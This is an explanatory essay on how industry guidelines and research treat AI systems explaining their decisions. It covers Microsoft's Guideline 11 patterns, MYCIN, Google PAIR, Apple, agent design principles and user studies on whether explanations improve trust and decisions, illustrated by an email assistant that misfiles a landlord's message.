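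If users trust a system more simply because it gives an explanation, an unfaithful explanation can also raise their trust. Microsoft's advice here is not entirely consistent, because two of its design patterns list greater user trust as a benefit without adding that the system must be trustworthy.

Microsoft also advises against giving a local explanation when the system has little confidence in its decision. The designer should consider telling the user about the uncertainty instead. This is a sensible way to avoid presenting a guess as a reasoned decision, but it fits poorly with Guideline 11's place in the group "when wrong". A system that estimates its confidence well will make more of its mistakes when confidence is low, so users could lose the explanation when they most want it. It would be better to tell the tenant both that the assistant was unsure and what decided the outcome.

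### Seven ways to build an explanation

Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* offers seven patterns for Guideline 11, labeled 11A to 11G. A pattern is a reusable solution to a common design problem. Patterns 11A and 11B deal with the scope of an explanation and the other five deal with its content, so a designer can combine them.

**11A: Local explanations.** Microsoft's *InterpretML* gives the example of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return. For one patient, the model predicts no recurrence, and the InterpretML software package lists the patient's attributes in order of their importance for that prediction, starting with a small tumour and a low degree of malignancy. The designer must know how much each attribute contributed to this patient's prediction, because a list of what usually matters could be wrong for an unusual patient. If the system does not pass this information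 to the interface, Microsoft suggests that designers press their team to generate it by known methods.

A **global explanation (11B)**, such as Google's list of the signals behind Gmail's importance markers, requires the designer to know how the system makes decisions across all its users and to recheck the description whenever the system changes. Microsoft warns against wording so vague that it could describe any AI product, and against calling the system "magic".

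**11C: Properties of the outputs.** A route planner, such as the one described in Microsoft's *Google Maps*, can show the travel time and tolls for each route it suggests. Microsoft's *Pattern 11C* (2021) tells designers to work with an AI specialist to find out which properties matter to the user. Knowing these properties is enough to help someone choose between routes, but to explain the planner's choice, the designer must also know which properties the planner used to rank them. For example, the planner can show an accurate toll that matters to the driver but had no effect on the ranking.

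Microsoft's *Pattern 11D* (2021) explains a system's behavior by mapping its inputs to its outputs. Microsoft lists Gmail as an example, and Gmail's note "Important mainly because of the people in the conversation" works this way. The designer must identify which attributes of the input the system uses and how they interact, then retrieve the most important ones. One pitfall Microsoft lists is a useful decision based on invalid reasoning. A faithful explanation would expose the invalid reasoning. A designer could avoid the embarrassment by writing a better-sounding reason, but an honest designer would show the bad reason or fix the system.

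Microsoft's *Pattern 11E*, "User behaviour mapped to outputs", recommends helping users connect what they have done with what the system decided. Netflix is one of the toolkit's examples, and its label "Because you watched", followed by a title, is a familiar explanation of this type. To use this label, the designer must know that watching the first film raised the second in the ranking. A separate program could instead choose the label afterwards by searching the user's history for something similar, but the label would then be plausible and true only by chance.

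**11F: Examples.** Microsoft's *Pattern 11F* suggests showing users cases similar to their own input. In Microsoft's *Image recognition*, a neural network identifies a drawing as an avocado, and the explanation shows avocado drawings from the network's training data. The designer must know which cases the network treats as similar, and these may differ from the ones a person would pick. Microsoft also notes that the examples won't help users if the network's measure of similarity isn't meaningful to them.

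**11G: "What if?"** Microsoft's *NerdWallet* describes a calculator that recommends whether to rent or buy a home. Users can change the house price, the interest rate or the number of years and see whether the recommendation changes. The designer must know that the simulation runs the same calculation as the original recommendation. If it does, users can run a counterfactual test themselves instead of relying on a written account of the cause.

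Microsoft's *Pattern 11G* (2021) recommends this approach when the system can calculate specific relationships between variables. It also warns of simulations in which the result changes unpredictably, or doesn't change even when the user repeatedly alters the input. Another example in the toolkit, Microsoft's *Jasper.ai*, describes a copywriting tool that is built on the language model GPT-3 and displays inputs and outputs side by side so that users can experiment. The tool carries that risk, because if it picks its words partly at random, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the user's edit.

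Microsoft also recommends letting users vary the things they can realistically control. The tenant cannot change the letting agency's address or the operator's instructions, but can add a preference such as "Messages about repairs are important". Rerunning the assistant with that preference would show whether it solves the problem, even if the original cause remained unknown.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

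Programs could explain themselves on request long before Microsoft published its guidelines. One was MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections that Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford University developed in the 1970s. It stored its medical knowledge as several hundred rules. One rule was, in effect, that if bacteria had infected the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism had probably entered through the gut, then there was evidence of strength 0.7 that the organism was *Bacteroides*.

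MYCIN worked backwards from a question, such as which organism was responsible. It looked for rules that could answer the question, then for the facts those rules needed. If it could not work out a fact from other rules, it asked the doctor. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already confirmed and the conclusion that would follow if the remaining conditions were met. Each further WHY displayed the rule that needed the previous rule's conclusion.

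HOW worked in the other direction. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and the program listed the rules that had supported it. Several rules might support the same one. If two had strengths $c_1$ and $c_2$, both positive, MYCIN combined them as

$$c = c_1 + c_2(1 - c_1)$$

Suppose a second rule, about the appearance of the bacteria under a microscope, also pointed to *Bacteroides* with strength 0.6. The combined strength would be 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.88. Since MYCIN had stored both rules and both numbers, it could report exactly what had produced the result. HOW matches Guideline 11 more closely than WHY does, because HOW explains a conclusion the program has already reached, while WHY explains a question it is still asking.

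MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program displayed the rules it had just applied, but they were often poor justifications. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, pointed out that the program did not contain the reasons behind them. For example, one rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Doctors follow it because the drug can discolour developing teeth, but MYCIN held only the age limit. A student who asked for an explanation would learn what caused the program's advice but not why the advice was good.

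The developers of such systems wanted explanations to assure doctors that the reasoning was sound, teach students, and persuade doctors to accept unexpected conclusions. A program that displays its own rules can do all of this without misrepresenting its reasoning. Without such rules, a developer can still produce persuasive explanations, but they may not reflect how the system reached its conclusions.

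### From medical rules to everyday sensors

By around 2000, researchers were building context-aware systems, which use sensors to guess what people are doing and act on the guess. For example, a phone might silence itself if it infers that its owner is in a meeting. Victoria Bellotti and Keith Edwards (2001), in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, argued that sensors would always miss some of what matters in human situations, such as whether the owner would welcome a particular interruption. They concluded that such systems should leave important decisions to people, and that people can make those decisions only if they understand what the system is doing.

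Bellotti and Edwards called this requirement intelligibility. A system that acts on inferences about its surroundings should be able to show users what it knows, how it knows it and what it is doing about it. The silent phone would need to show that it has inferred a meeting from the calendar and is holding back calls. Intelligibility goes further than Guideline 11 because it applies while the system is acting, so that the owner can step in before missing a call, and because it covers the evidence as well as the action. An email assistant that met this requirement would show the tenant on Monday that it had classified the landlord's message as a circular.

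Guideline 11 has no equivalent of their other requirement, accountability, which concerns the people who use a system. Accountability requires that when a system acts for people or passes on information about them, those affected can see who is involved and what they are doing.

Brian Lim and Anind Dey (2009) observed that users may not care about everything a system could reveal, so they studied what users want to know. *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* reports two experiments with scenarios based on four real applications. In the first, they collected the kinds of information participants wanted and in what circumstances. In the second, they asked participants directly about those kinds of information and tested whether receiving them would satisfy people.

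Their list of questions is broader than the single "why" in Guideline 11. The tenant could ask several of them about the landlord's message:

- Why did the assistant mark it as unimportant?
- Why didn't it mark it as important?
- What information did the assistant use?
- How certain was it?
- What would it do if the message came from another address?
- How can the tenant get such messages into the inbox in future?

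These questions call for different replies, though the same facts may answer more than one of them. "The message came from a no-reply address" might answer the first question but be a poor reply to the second, if a message from a personal address would also have ended up at the bottom. Patterns 11D and 11G cover the questions about information and about changes to the input. None of the seven patterns is devoted to why a system did not do something else, although a user who has just noticed a mistake will often want to know that.

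### Where the reason is stored

A route planner can easily answer a "why not" question if it chooses routes by travel time. It adds up the estimated times for the stretches of road on each route and picks the lowest total. If the motorway takes 24 minutes and the coast road takes 31, "fastest route" faithfully explains the planner's choice, and "seven minutes slower" explains why it did not suggest the coast road. If the planner also adds a penalty for tolls, a designer can look up the penalty and include it in the explanation.

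MYCIN stored its reasons as rules, and the planner stores them as totals, so a designer can copy the reasons from either program to the screen. A designer can't do this with a language model because it has no comparable record of its reasons.

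## How do other guidelines treat explanation, and what changes with agents?

Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team published its *People + AI Guidebook* in 2019, in the same month as Microsoft's guidelines. The chapter *Explainability + Trust* acknowledges that even the developers may not know precisely how a system works. In other cases, they know the reasoning but can't explain it in terms users would understand. The team therefore usually recommends a partial explanation, which leaves out whatever is unknown, too complex or not useful to the user.

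### Google's partial explanations

One of the team's examples is an app that identifies plants from photographs. It might tell the user that a plant is probably poison oak because of certain features, or that a leaf is not a maple because it doesn't have five points. The maple explanation answers a "why not" question, and none of Microsoft's seven patterns is devoted to questions of that kind.

The remark about the maple is faithful only if the number of points affected the model's answer. If a designer copied it from a field guide, it would be true of maples but might not describe how the model reached its answer. Google PAIR notes that developers can often tell which data most influenced a simple statistical model's output. For complex models, this is still a research problem that developers can only sometimes solve.

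When the reasons for an answer are hard to find, the team, like Microsoft, suggests showing similar examples or letting users experiment. Someone who suspects leaf colour misled the app can photograph the bush in more even light and see whether the answer changes. The app can also show other likely plants, or a confidence percentage, which avoids the risk of a false explanation because it doesn't give a reason.

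The team wants explanations to follow the user's actions and to be fuller when more is at stake. A running app that picks a route for someone recovering from an injury should mention the flat ground, even surface and slow pace, instead of just saying it has adjusted the route. By that standard, the tenant's assistant could file a shop's newsletter without explanation but should give a reason for hiding a message about access to the flat. However, the assistant failed to recognise that this message mattered, so it could not tell that hiding it needed an explanation.

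The team sees no need to explain a phone camera that adjusts to the light, and it advises against revealing trade secrets or private data. But for software that governments use in sentencing criminals, it wants an explanation detailed enough for a third party to replicate the results. Even this might not be enough for a language model, because an outsider who had the weights, the full context and the settings for random choices could reproduce the tenant's label exactly without knowing what caused it.

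Google PAIR's *Explain the benefit, not the technology* advises companies to concentrate on how AI improves a product and not to emphasise the underlying technology. This advice conflicts less than its title suggests with the requirement that a system explain its actions, because it is mainly about introducing a product, and Google PAIR's *Mental Models* adds that curious users can get more detail from tooltips. Still, a company that followed the advice when answering the tenant might write "Smart sorting keeps your inbox clear", which gives the tenant a benefit instead of a reason.

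### Apple's attributions

Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines* are for outside developers whose apps run on its devices. They use "attribution" to mean a short note that gives the basis for a result "without explaining exactly how a model works". An app that suggests a thriller might add "Because you've read mysteries". Developers decide whether to include such a note, depending on how they want it to affect people. Apple also recommends attributions to help people understand mistakes.

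Apple considers a bare number less useful. If a music feature displays "97% match" next to a new song, the listener doesn't learn enough to make a choice, so Apple advises developers to translate such figures into ideas people already understand. *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2023) condenses this advice to writing "because you" instead of "97%". The translation is risky because the number comes from the model's calculation, but the designer may have to guess which reason to put in its place.

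### What the 2020 comparison found

In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 59 from Apple and 113 from Google. They sorted the individual statements into twelve categories by similarity and calculated how much of each company's advice fell into each.

The "Explainability" category contains only twelve guidelines: nine from Google, two from Apple and one from Microsoft. The Microsoft entry is "Show contextually relevant information", which is hardly about explanation. Guideline 11 went into the category for expectations and mental models, which took nearly 40 per cent of Microsoft's list. Counting by label alone therefore makes it look as if Microsoft had almost nothing to offer on explanation. Google's count is also inflated, because one of its nine entries is just a chapter title and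 another concerns the wording of feedback options.

The category for mental models also includes Apple's heading "Keep attributions factual and based on objective analysis," which is the closest any of the three sets comes to requiring truth. The heading still doesn't require the note to name what produced the result.

Wright and colleagues also found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and tested its guidelines. Google cited research but had no comparable user study, and Apple gave neither references nor data. Wright and colleagues described many of the guidelines as aspirational and called for research on how far companies, including these three, follow them.

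Teams may also consult guidelines too late. Ahmad and colleagues surveyed 29 professionals, and most agreed that teams should address all the human-centred concerns in such guidelines while working out a product's requirements. The timing matters for explanation because once a team has built its product on a language model, it can't add a record of the model's reasons by redesigning the interface.

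### Guidelines for generative AI

The three sets of guidelines date from a time when most AI products classified, ranked or predicted things. Generative products instead create drafts, images or code. The user describes the result they want, and the model determines how to produce it.

*The rulebook for designing AI experiences* (Czerna, 2026) summarises six principles for generative AI products that a team at IBM Research published in 2024. Three rework familiar concerns: designing responsibly, helping users form an accurate mental model, and encouraging an appropriate degree of trust. The other three deal with features new to generative systems. Designers should allow for the same prompt producing different results, give users ways to shape the output, and be open that plausible results may be inaccurate, incomplete or biased.

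None of the six is devoted to explaining why the system produced a particular output. That is understandable when the output is a draft. If the assistant writes "Thursday suits me" instead of "Thursday is fine", the reason may be little more than chance, and the tenant mainly needs to know whether the reply is correct. But the same model also decides which messages the tenant sees, and the older question of why the system acted as it did still applies to those decisions.

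| Guidelines | Who explains | What | When | Must it be true to the system's workings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The product | Why the system behaved as it did | Afterwards, if the user wants it | Guideline 11 does not specify; the toolkit warns about accuracy only for global explanations |
| Google PAIR | The product team | Whatever affects trust and decisions | At the start, after a user's action, and when stakes are high | No general rule, but full disclosure in cases such as sentencing |
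| Apple | The app's developer, who may choose not to | The basis for a result | Alongside the result | It must be factual but need not show how the model works |
| IBM, in Czerna's summary | The product team | What the system can do and where its output may be wrong | No set time | Openness about flaws in the output, with no separate rule about reasons |

Czerna argues that the Microsoft, Google and IBM guidelines have fairly robust foundations because the three companies developed them independently and reached similar conclusions. They were less independent than that suggests, since Amershi and colleagues gathered guidelines from outside Microsoft and Google drew on academic research. Czerna's list of shared principles includes openness about a system's abilities and limits, user control, feedback and graceful failure, but not reasons for individual outputs.

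Generative models also made explanations much easier to produce. In *Pattern 1B*, Microsoft recommends its explanation patterns when "the system is capable of generating explanations". That condition once excluded many products, but a language model can write an explanation of anything. Another example in Microsoft's toolkit shows that such explanations may have little value. It gives one explanation supporting and one refuting the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The refutation is that several spacecraft must have visited because people have proposed future missions, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict the claim of more than 13. Microsoft presents such pairs as a way to show users how well a system performs, and the faulty reasoning in this one is easy to see.

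The companies have since turned to generative products and given less attention to explaining a system's reasons. At Google's 2024 developer conference, the session *People-centered AI* applied a recently updated version of the guidebook to these products. Czerna reports that adapting the guidebook still raises more questions than it answers. Apple's session *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) teaches developers how to write instructions for the language model on its devices, keep its output safe and test the results. None of the session's stated chapter topics is explaining an output to users.

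### When the assistant can act

In current usage, an agent is a language model that takes actions through tools over many steps. Suppose the tenant allows the email assistant to act as well as sort. It reads the landlord's message, checks the calendar, moves a dental appointment from Thursday to the following month and confirms the plumber's visit. If the tenant has a toothache, an explanation on Friday would come too late because the original appointment time would have passed. The assistant would also have more decisions to explain, and the tenant may accept the plumber's visit but object to the moved appointment.

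Microsoft's advice for agents is mainly about keeping users informed and in control. *UX design for agents* lists transparency, control and consistency as the foundations of every agent. *Agentic design patterns*, part of a Microsoft course for developers, describes transparency as telling users that AI is involved, how it works, what it has done, and how they can give feedback and change it. The agent's status should also be visible at all times. Like Norman's bank statement, this leaves out the reasons.

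In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge agents by how they work with people as well as by how many tasks they can complete alone. To find out what that requires, they searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for work published since 2019 and narrowed 216 records to 106 papers. They drew fourteen principles from these papers and grouped them into four stages: initially, during interaction, over time, and when things go wrong.

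"Make Intent Transparent" applies during the interaction stage. The agent should show its reasoning and intentions in a depth that suits the complexity of the task and the user's expertise. According to Zhu and colleagues, too much explanation makes people less efficient, and too little erodes their trust. The tenant's agent might therefore archive a newsletter without comment, but say before changing the calendar that it intends to move the dentist appointment because the plumber can only come on Thursday. This lets the tenant stop the agent before it acts, whereas an explanation under Guideline 11 comes too late for that.

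The evidence for this principle is uneven. Zhu and colleagues cite seven papers. In one, explanations of an agent's behaviour improved people's performance, especially in complex systems. In another, a structured account of the agent's plan helped people understand it. Others argue for transparency or propose a way to provide it. None of the findings described directly shows that long explanations slow people down or that short ones reduce trust, so the advice about how detailed explanations should be is more a sensible guess than a finding.

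Another problem with applying this research to language models is that many of the agents in it were scripted or followed rules. Zhu and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their principles reflect the relationship between a person and an agent, whatever technology the agent uses. This is a good defence of principles such as letting the user interrupt, but it works less well for visible reasoning, because a scripted agent can display its stored plan and a language model has nothing comparable to display.

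### Explaining a mistake and admitting it

When a system fails, Zhu and colleagues advise that it both explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake. They rely mainly on a 2021 study by Kox and colleagues, who found that explanations and expressions of regret help repair trust in different ways and work best together. They also cite Liu and Cao, who found that an apology from an AI agent can be more effective than one from a human when people attribute the failure to technical or outside causes, but is less effective when they attribute it to an internal or human error.

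These studies measured whether people recovered their trust, not whether the explanation was true. A company that wanted users to forgive its agent would have a reason to blame outside causes even when those causes weren't responsible. If the assistant wrongly blamed the letting agency's mail server, the tenant might forgive it and then miss the next message too.

Expressions of regret also fit badly with Microsoft's *Principles for responsible agent design*, which warns against simulating emotions with phrases such as "I'm proud of you". A plain admission such as "The assistant wrongly filed this message as a circular" avoids the conflict by acknowledging the mistake without claiming that the software feels sorry.

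### The trial on nine systems

Three members of the team tried the principles on nine products: the general assistants ChatGPT, Claude Chat and Manus, the programming agent Claude Code, the design tool Claude Design, the mental health chatbot Ash, the personal finance assistant Pine AI, the research search engine Consensus and the companion service Character.ai. Each product took about an hour and a half. The evaluators used the product first as newcomers and then as returning users, and rated it from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed) on every principle that applied.

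ChatGPT averaged +1.14, Claude Chat +0.64 and Claude Code +0.43. Four products averaged below zero: Character.ai (−0.36), Consensus (−0.31), Pine AI (−0.25) and Ash (−0.20). Zhu and colleagues list the visibility of intentions among the principles that products in these four fields were most likely to violate, although overall, products best followed the principles that apply during interaction. They want companies to treat visible intentions, accurate expectations and the prevention of unhealthy dependency as non-negotiable.

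The discussion of the results doesn't single out the rule about admitting mistakes. Evaluators had trouble seeing how agents recover from failures without deliberately causing some. The related principle of matching the recovery to the type of failure applied to only four of the nine products.

The scores are best read as a demonstration of the method. The evaluators had written the principles themselves and revised the wording as they went along, whereas Amershi and colleagues at least gave their guidelines to 49 outside practitioners. The published chart shows one evaluator's rating for each principle and product, so readers can't tell how far the evaluators agreed. Ninety minutes is also very little time to judge how a product behaves over months. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive and high-stakes settings follow the principles least, but they include Consensus,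 which searches academic papers, in that group. The three top scorers also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the gap may partly reflect the developers' resources rather than the setting.

As with Guideline 11, evaluators can see that an agent displays its intentions but not whether they are its real ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest measures for some of their principles, such as checking whether users can interrupt or redirect an agent, but none for displaying intentions. Evaluators could easily measure part of this by comparing what an agent announces with what it does. If it says it will move the dental appointment and leave everything else alone, they can check the calendar, but they can't check its stated reason for the move in the same way.

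## Do explanations help the people who get them?

Guidelines on explanation mostly assume that users benefit, but "benefit" can mean several things, and a study that measures one of them gives little evidence about the others. For example, an agent could satisfy the tenant with a false reason for moving the dental appointment, or give a true reason that doesn't help.

Suppose the email assistant gives a reason for every label. The tenant may like having the reasons, or may come to trust the assistant more. If the reasons improve the tenant's understanding, the tenant should be able to predict what the assistant will do with the next message. If they improve the tenant's decisions, the tenant will open more of the hidden messages that matter and waste less time on the rest. Researchers also record how often people accept a system's output. They call this reliance, and it differs from trust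 because it is a behaviour rather than an attitude. More reliance improves decisions only when the extra outputs that people accept are right.

### Do people want explanations?

*Are Explanations Always Important?* (Bunt, Lount and Lauzon, 2012) reports interviews with 21 people about products that they already used and whose mistakes do little harm. They could often make sense of a product without an explanation and tended to think that reading one wasn't worth the effort. In another study, 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7 per cent of their entries.

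This measures people's wish for explanations, which can be important even when it is rare. The tenant has no reason to ask about the hundreds of messages that reach the right place. The vignette experiments by Li and colleagues also measured liking, but their readers didn't have to interrupt other work to read an explanation.

### Reasons with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no information. The term comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, which *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes and adapts to software. Langer's team approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93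 per cent if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten saw placebic ones, which contained no information about how the app processed the data. One placebic explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." On a five-point scale, the median response to a statement about trusting the algorithm was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. People who saw placebic explanations also felt they understood how the app processed the data about as well as people who saw real ones did.

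For lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. It is hard to judge whether this was a better or worse decision, because the mother wanted both to lose weight and to avoid salad. The placebic text for lunch was also not quite empty, because it said that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who followed it said they wanted the best result. Each group had only ten people, so Eiband and colleagues rightly describe the results without testing them statistically.

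Other experiments suggest that bad explanations can also reduce trust or reliance. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, and most went with their own intuition. The effect of an explanation seems to depend on whether people read it and whether they already have an opinion.

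### Can a person and an AI beat either alone?

Many researchers hoped that explanations would improve decisions by helping people notice when an AI was wrong. In early studies, people who saw an AI's advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone. However, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually far better at the task than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87.0 per cent, and the two together 74.6 per cent, so people would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

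A fairer test is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as good as people were. They recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions. Some participants saw its answer and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted passages for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

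People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone in every condition, but adding explanations to the AI's confidence score did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, participants were 89 per cent accurate with the score alone and 88 per cent accurate when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. With about 100 people in each condition, a large benefit would have been visible. The average combined two opposite effects: explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law school questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot.

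The participants' opinions were a poor guide to their accuracy. On the law school questions, some participants saw written arguments that covered the AI's answer and, when its confidence was low, its second choice as well. Of these, 63 per cent said the AI's help was useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only a confidence score, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. An expert who had no part in producing the AI's answers wrote the arguments, so they could not have been faithful accounts of the AI's reasoning.

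Some researchers measure understanding by testing whether an explanation helps people guess what the model will predict. Bansal and colleagues cite evidence that this test can favour different explanations from the ones that help people decide, so it is not a safe substitute for measuring decisions.

### When more agreement means more mistakes

An invented example shows how these opposite effects combine. The assistant labels 100 of the tenant's messages unimportant, and the tenant opens only those whose labels they don't accept. Without explanations, the tenant accepts 80 per cent of the right labels and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 90 and 70 per cent. A decision is correct if the tenant leaves an unimportant message unopened or opens an important one.

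| | Assistant right about 80 messages | Assistant right about 70 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without explanations | 64 + 12 = 76 | 56 + 18 = 74 |
| Correct decisions with explanations | 72 + 6 = 78 | 63 + 9 = 72 |

The same explanations help with the better assistant and do harm with the worse one. Let $a$ be the share of labels that are right, $\Delta r$ the rise in acceptance of right labels and $\Delta w$ the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. Overall accuracy changes by

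$$a\,\Delta r - (1-a)\,\Delta w$$

and therefore falls when

$$a < \frac{\Delta w}{\Delta r + \Delta w}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is 0.1 and $\Delta w$ is 0.3, so accuracy falls if the assistant is right less than 75 per cent of the time. If explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, accuracy would fall only if the assistant were wrong more often than right.

Explanations can also raise accuracy while increasing the more serious errors. With the better assistant, they reduce the number of circulars that the tenant opens for nothing from 16 to 8, but they increase the number of important messages that the tenant misses from 8 to 14. Opening a circular wastes a few seconds, while missing a message may mean missing the plumber's visit. With explanations, the tenant makes 78 correct decisions, which is still slightly fewer than someone who accepts all 100 labels. Bansal and colleagues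 found the same problem in the earlier studies.

### Making people think first

People may accept wrong answers because they do not examine the explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave suggestions, three-quarters of which were right. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised on the plate and compared possible replacements by carbohydrates and flavour.

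Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs that interrupt quick decisions, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing functions. In one, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they chose an answer first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

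When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice immediately found the right ingredient to remove only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people without any AI. The forcing designs raised the figure to 27 per cent and cut over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent. Over all the questions, however, participants with the forcing designs did no better than those who saw the advice immediately (57 against 56 per cent), so they presumably did slightly worse when the AI was right. Because every design with an AI also included explanations, the experiment can compare ways of presenting them but cannot isolate the effect of having them.

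Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could therefore pick the one that protected them least from the AI's mistakes. With the forcing designs, only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly at choosing both ingredients when the AI was wrong, though other participants also got better at finding the ingredient to remove.

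### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for these disappointing results. It argues that an explanation helps someone decide to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer with less effort than it would take to work it out alone. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which is different from letting someone verify it.

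Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. An AI claims that there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the claim but not refute it, because another path may exist even if the one drawn is faulty. If the AI instead claims that one of three exits is the nearest, a path to that exit alone is little help. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest path to each of the three would be enough.

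The form of an explanation does not determine whether readers can use it to check an AI's answer. If an AI gives Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that states it in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader learns little about whether the label is right, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

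Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five cases, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the 24 cases in which they judged that it did not, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. Both had also worked on the study by Bansal and colleagues, which supplies two of those three cases, so that study is not independent support for their view.

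The meal experiment suggests that being able to check an AI's advice is not enough for people to catch its errors. When the AI was wrong, its list of recognised ingredients left out the one highest in carbohydrates. People could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photograph, but almost everyone who saw the advice immediately missed it. Fok and Weld allow for this, noting that people differ in how willing they are to engage with an explanation and that an easier check might make forcing designs less tiresome.

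They also argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. In the landlord's case, "the message came from a no-reply address" might be perfectly faithful, but it does not help the tenant judge whether the message matters. A quotation such as "access needed on Thursday" would show at once that the label was wrong, even if the model had given those words no weight. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, likewise says that users mainly need help deciding whether an output is right and how to fix it. If a model writes a spreadsheet formula, for instance, explaining the formula is more useful than explaining the model.

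### Explanations from language models

Language models usually give supporting details with an answer, even when nobody asks for them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean these details, which justify the answer but need not be faithful to how the model produced it. In the first study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them.

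For the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had got right. Participants saw responses from a fictional model named Theta, which the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants did not know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Because half the answers were right, averaging participants' accuracy on right and wrong answers gives the last column:

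| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as Fok and Weld would expect of something people can check. When participants had an explanation without sources, they rated the justification for a wrong answer at 5.51 on a seven-point scale and for a right answer at 5.52, so they could not tell good support from bad. Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer, from 71.4 to 28.2 per cent, and the fall for wrong answers was similar.

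By the formula above, these explanations would raise overall accuracy for any model that is right more than about 29 per cent of the time, because they raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by only 4.6. If sources are already present, adding an explanation helps only when the model is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. These thresholds can't be assumed to hold for other products, because the questions were deliberately misleading and people who saw a bare answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Still, explanations can both increase over-reliance and improve accuracy in the same data.

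Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not, though people who click may also be more careful in other ways. Some participants said that simply seeing links made an answer more credible. All the sources in the experiment were real and relevant, but Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which search engines built on language models often gave inaccurate ones. Inaccurate sources could make an answer seem more credible without helping people check it.

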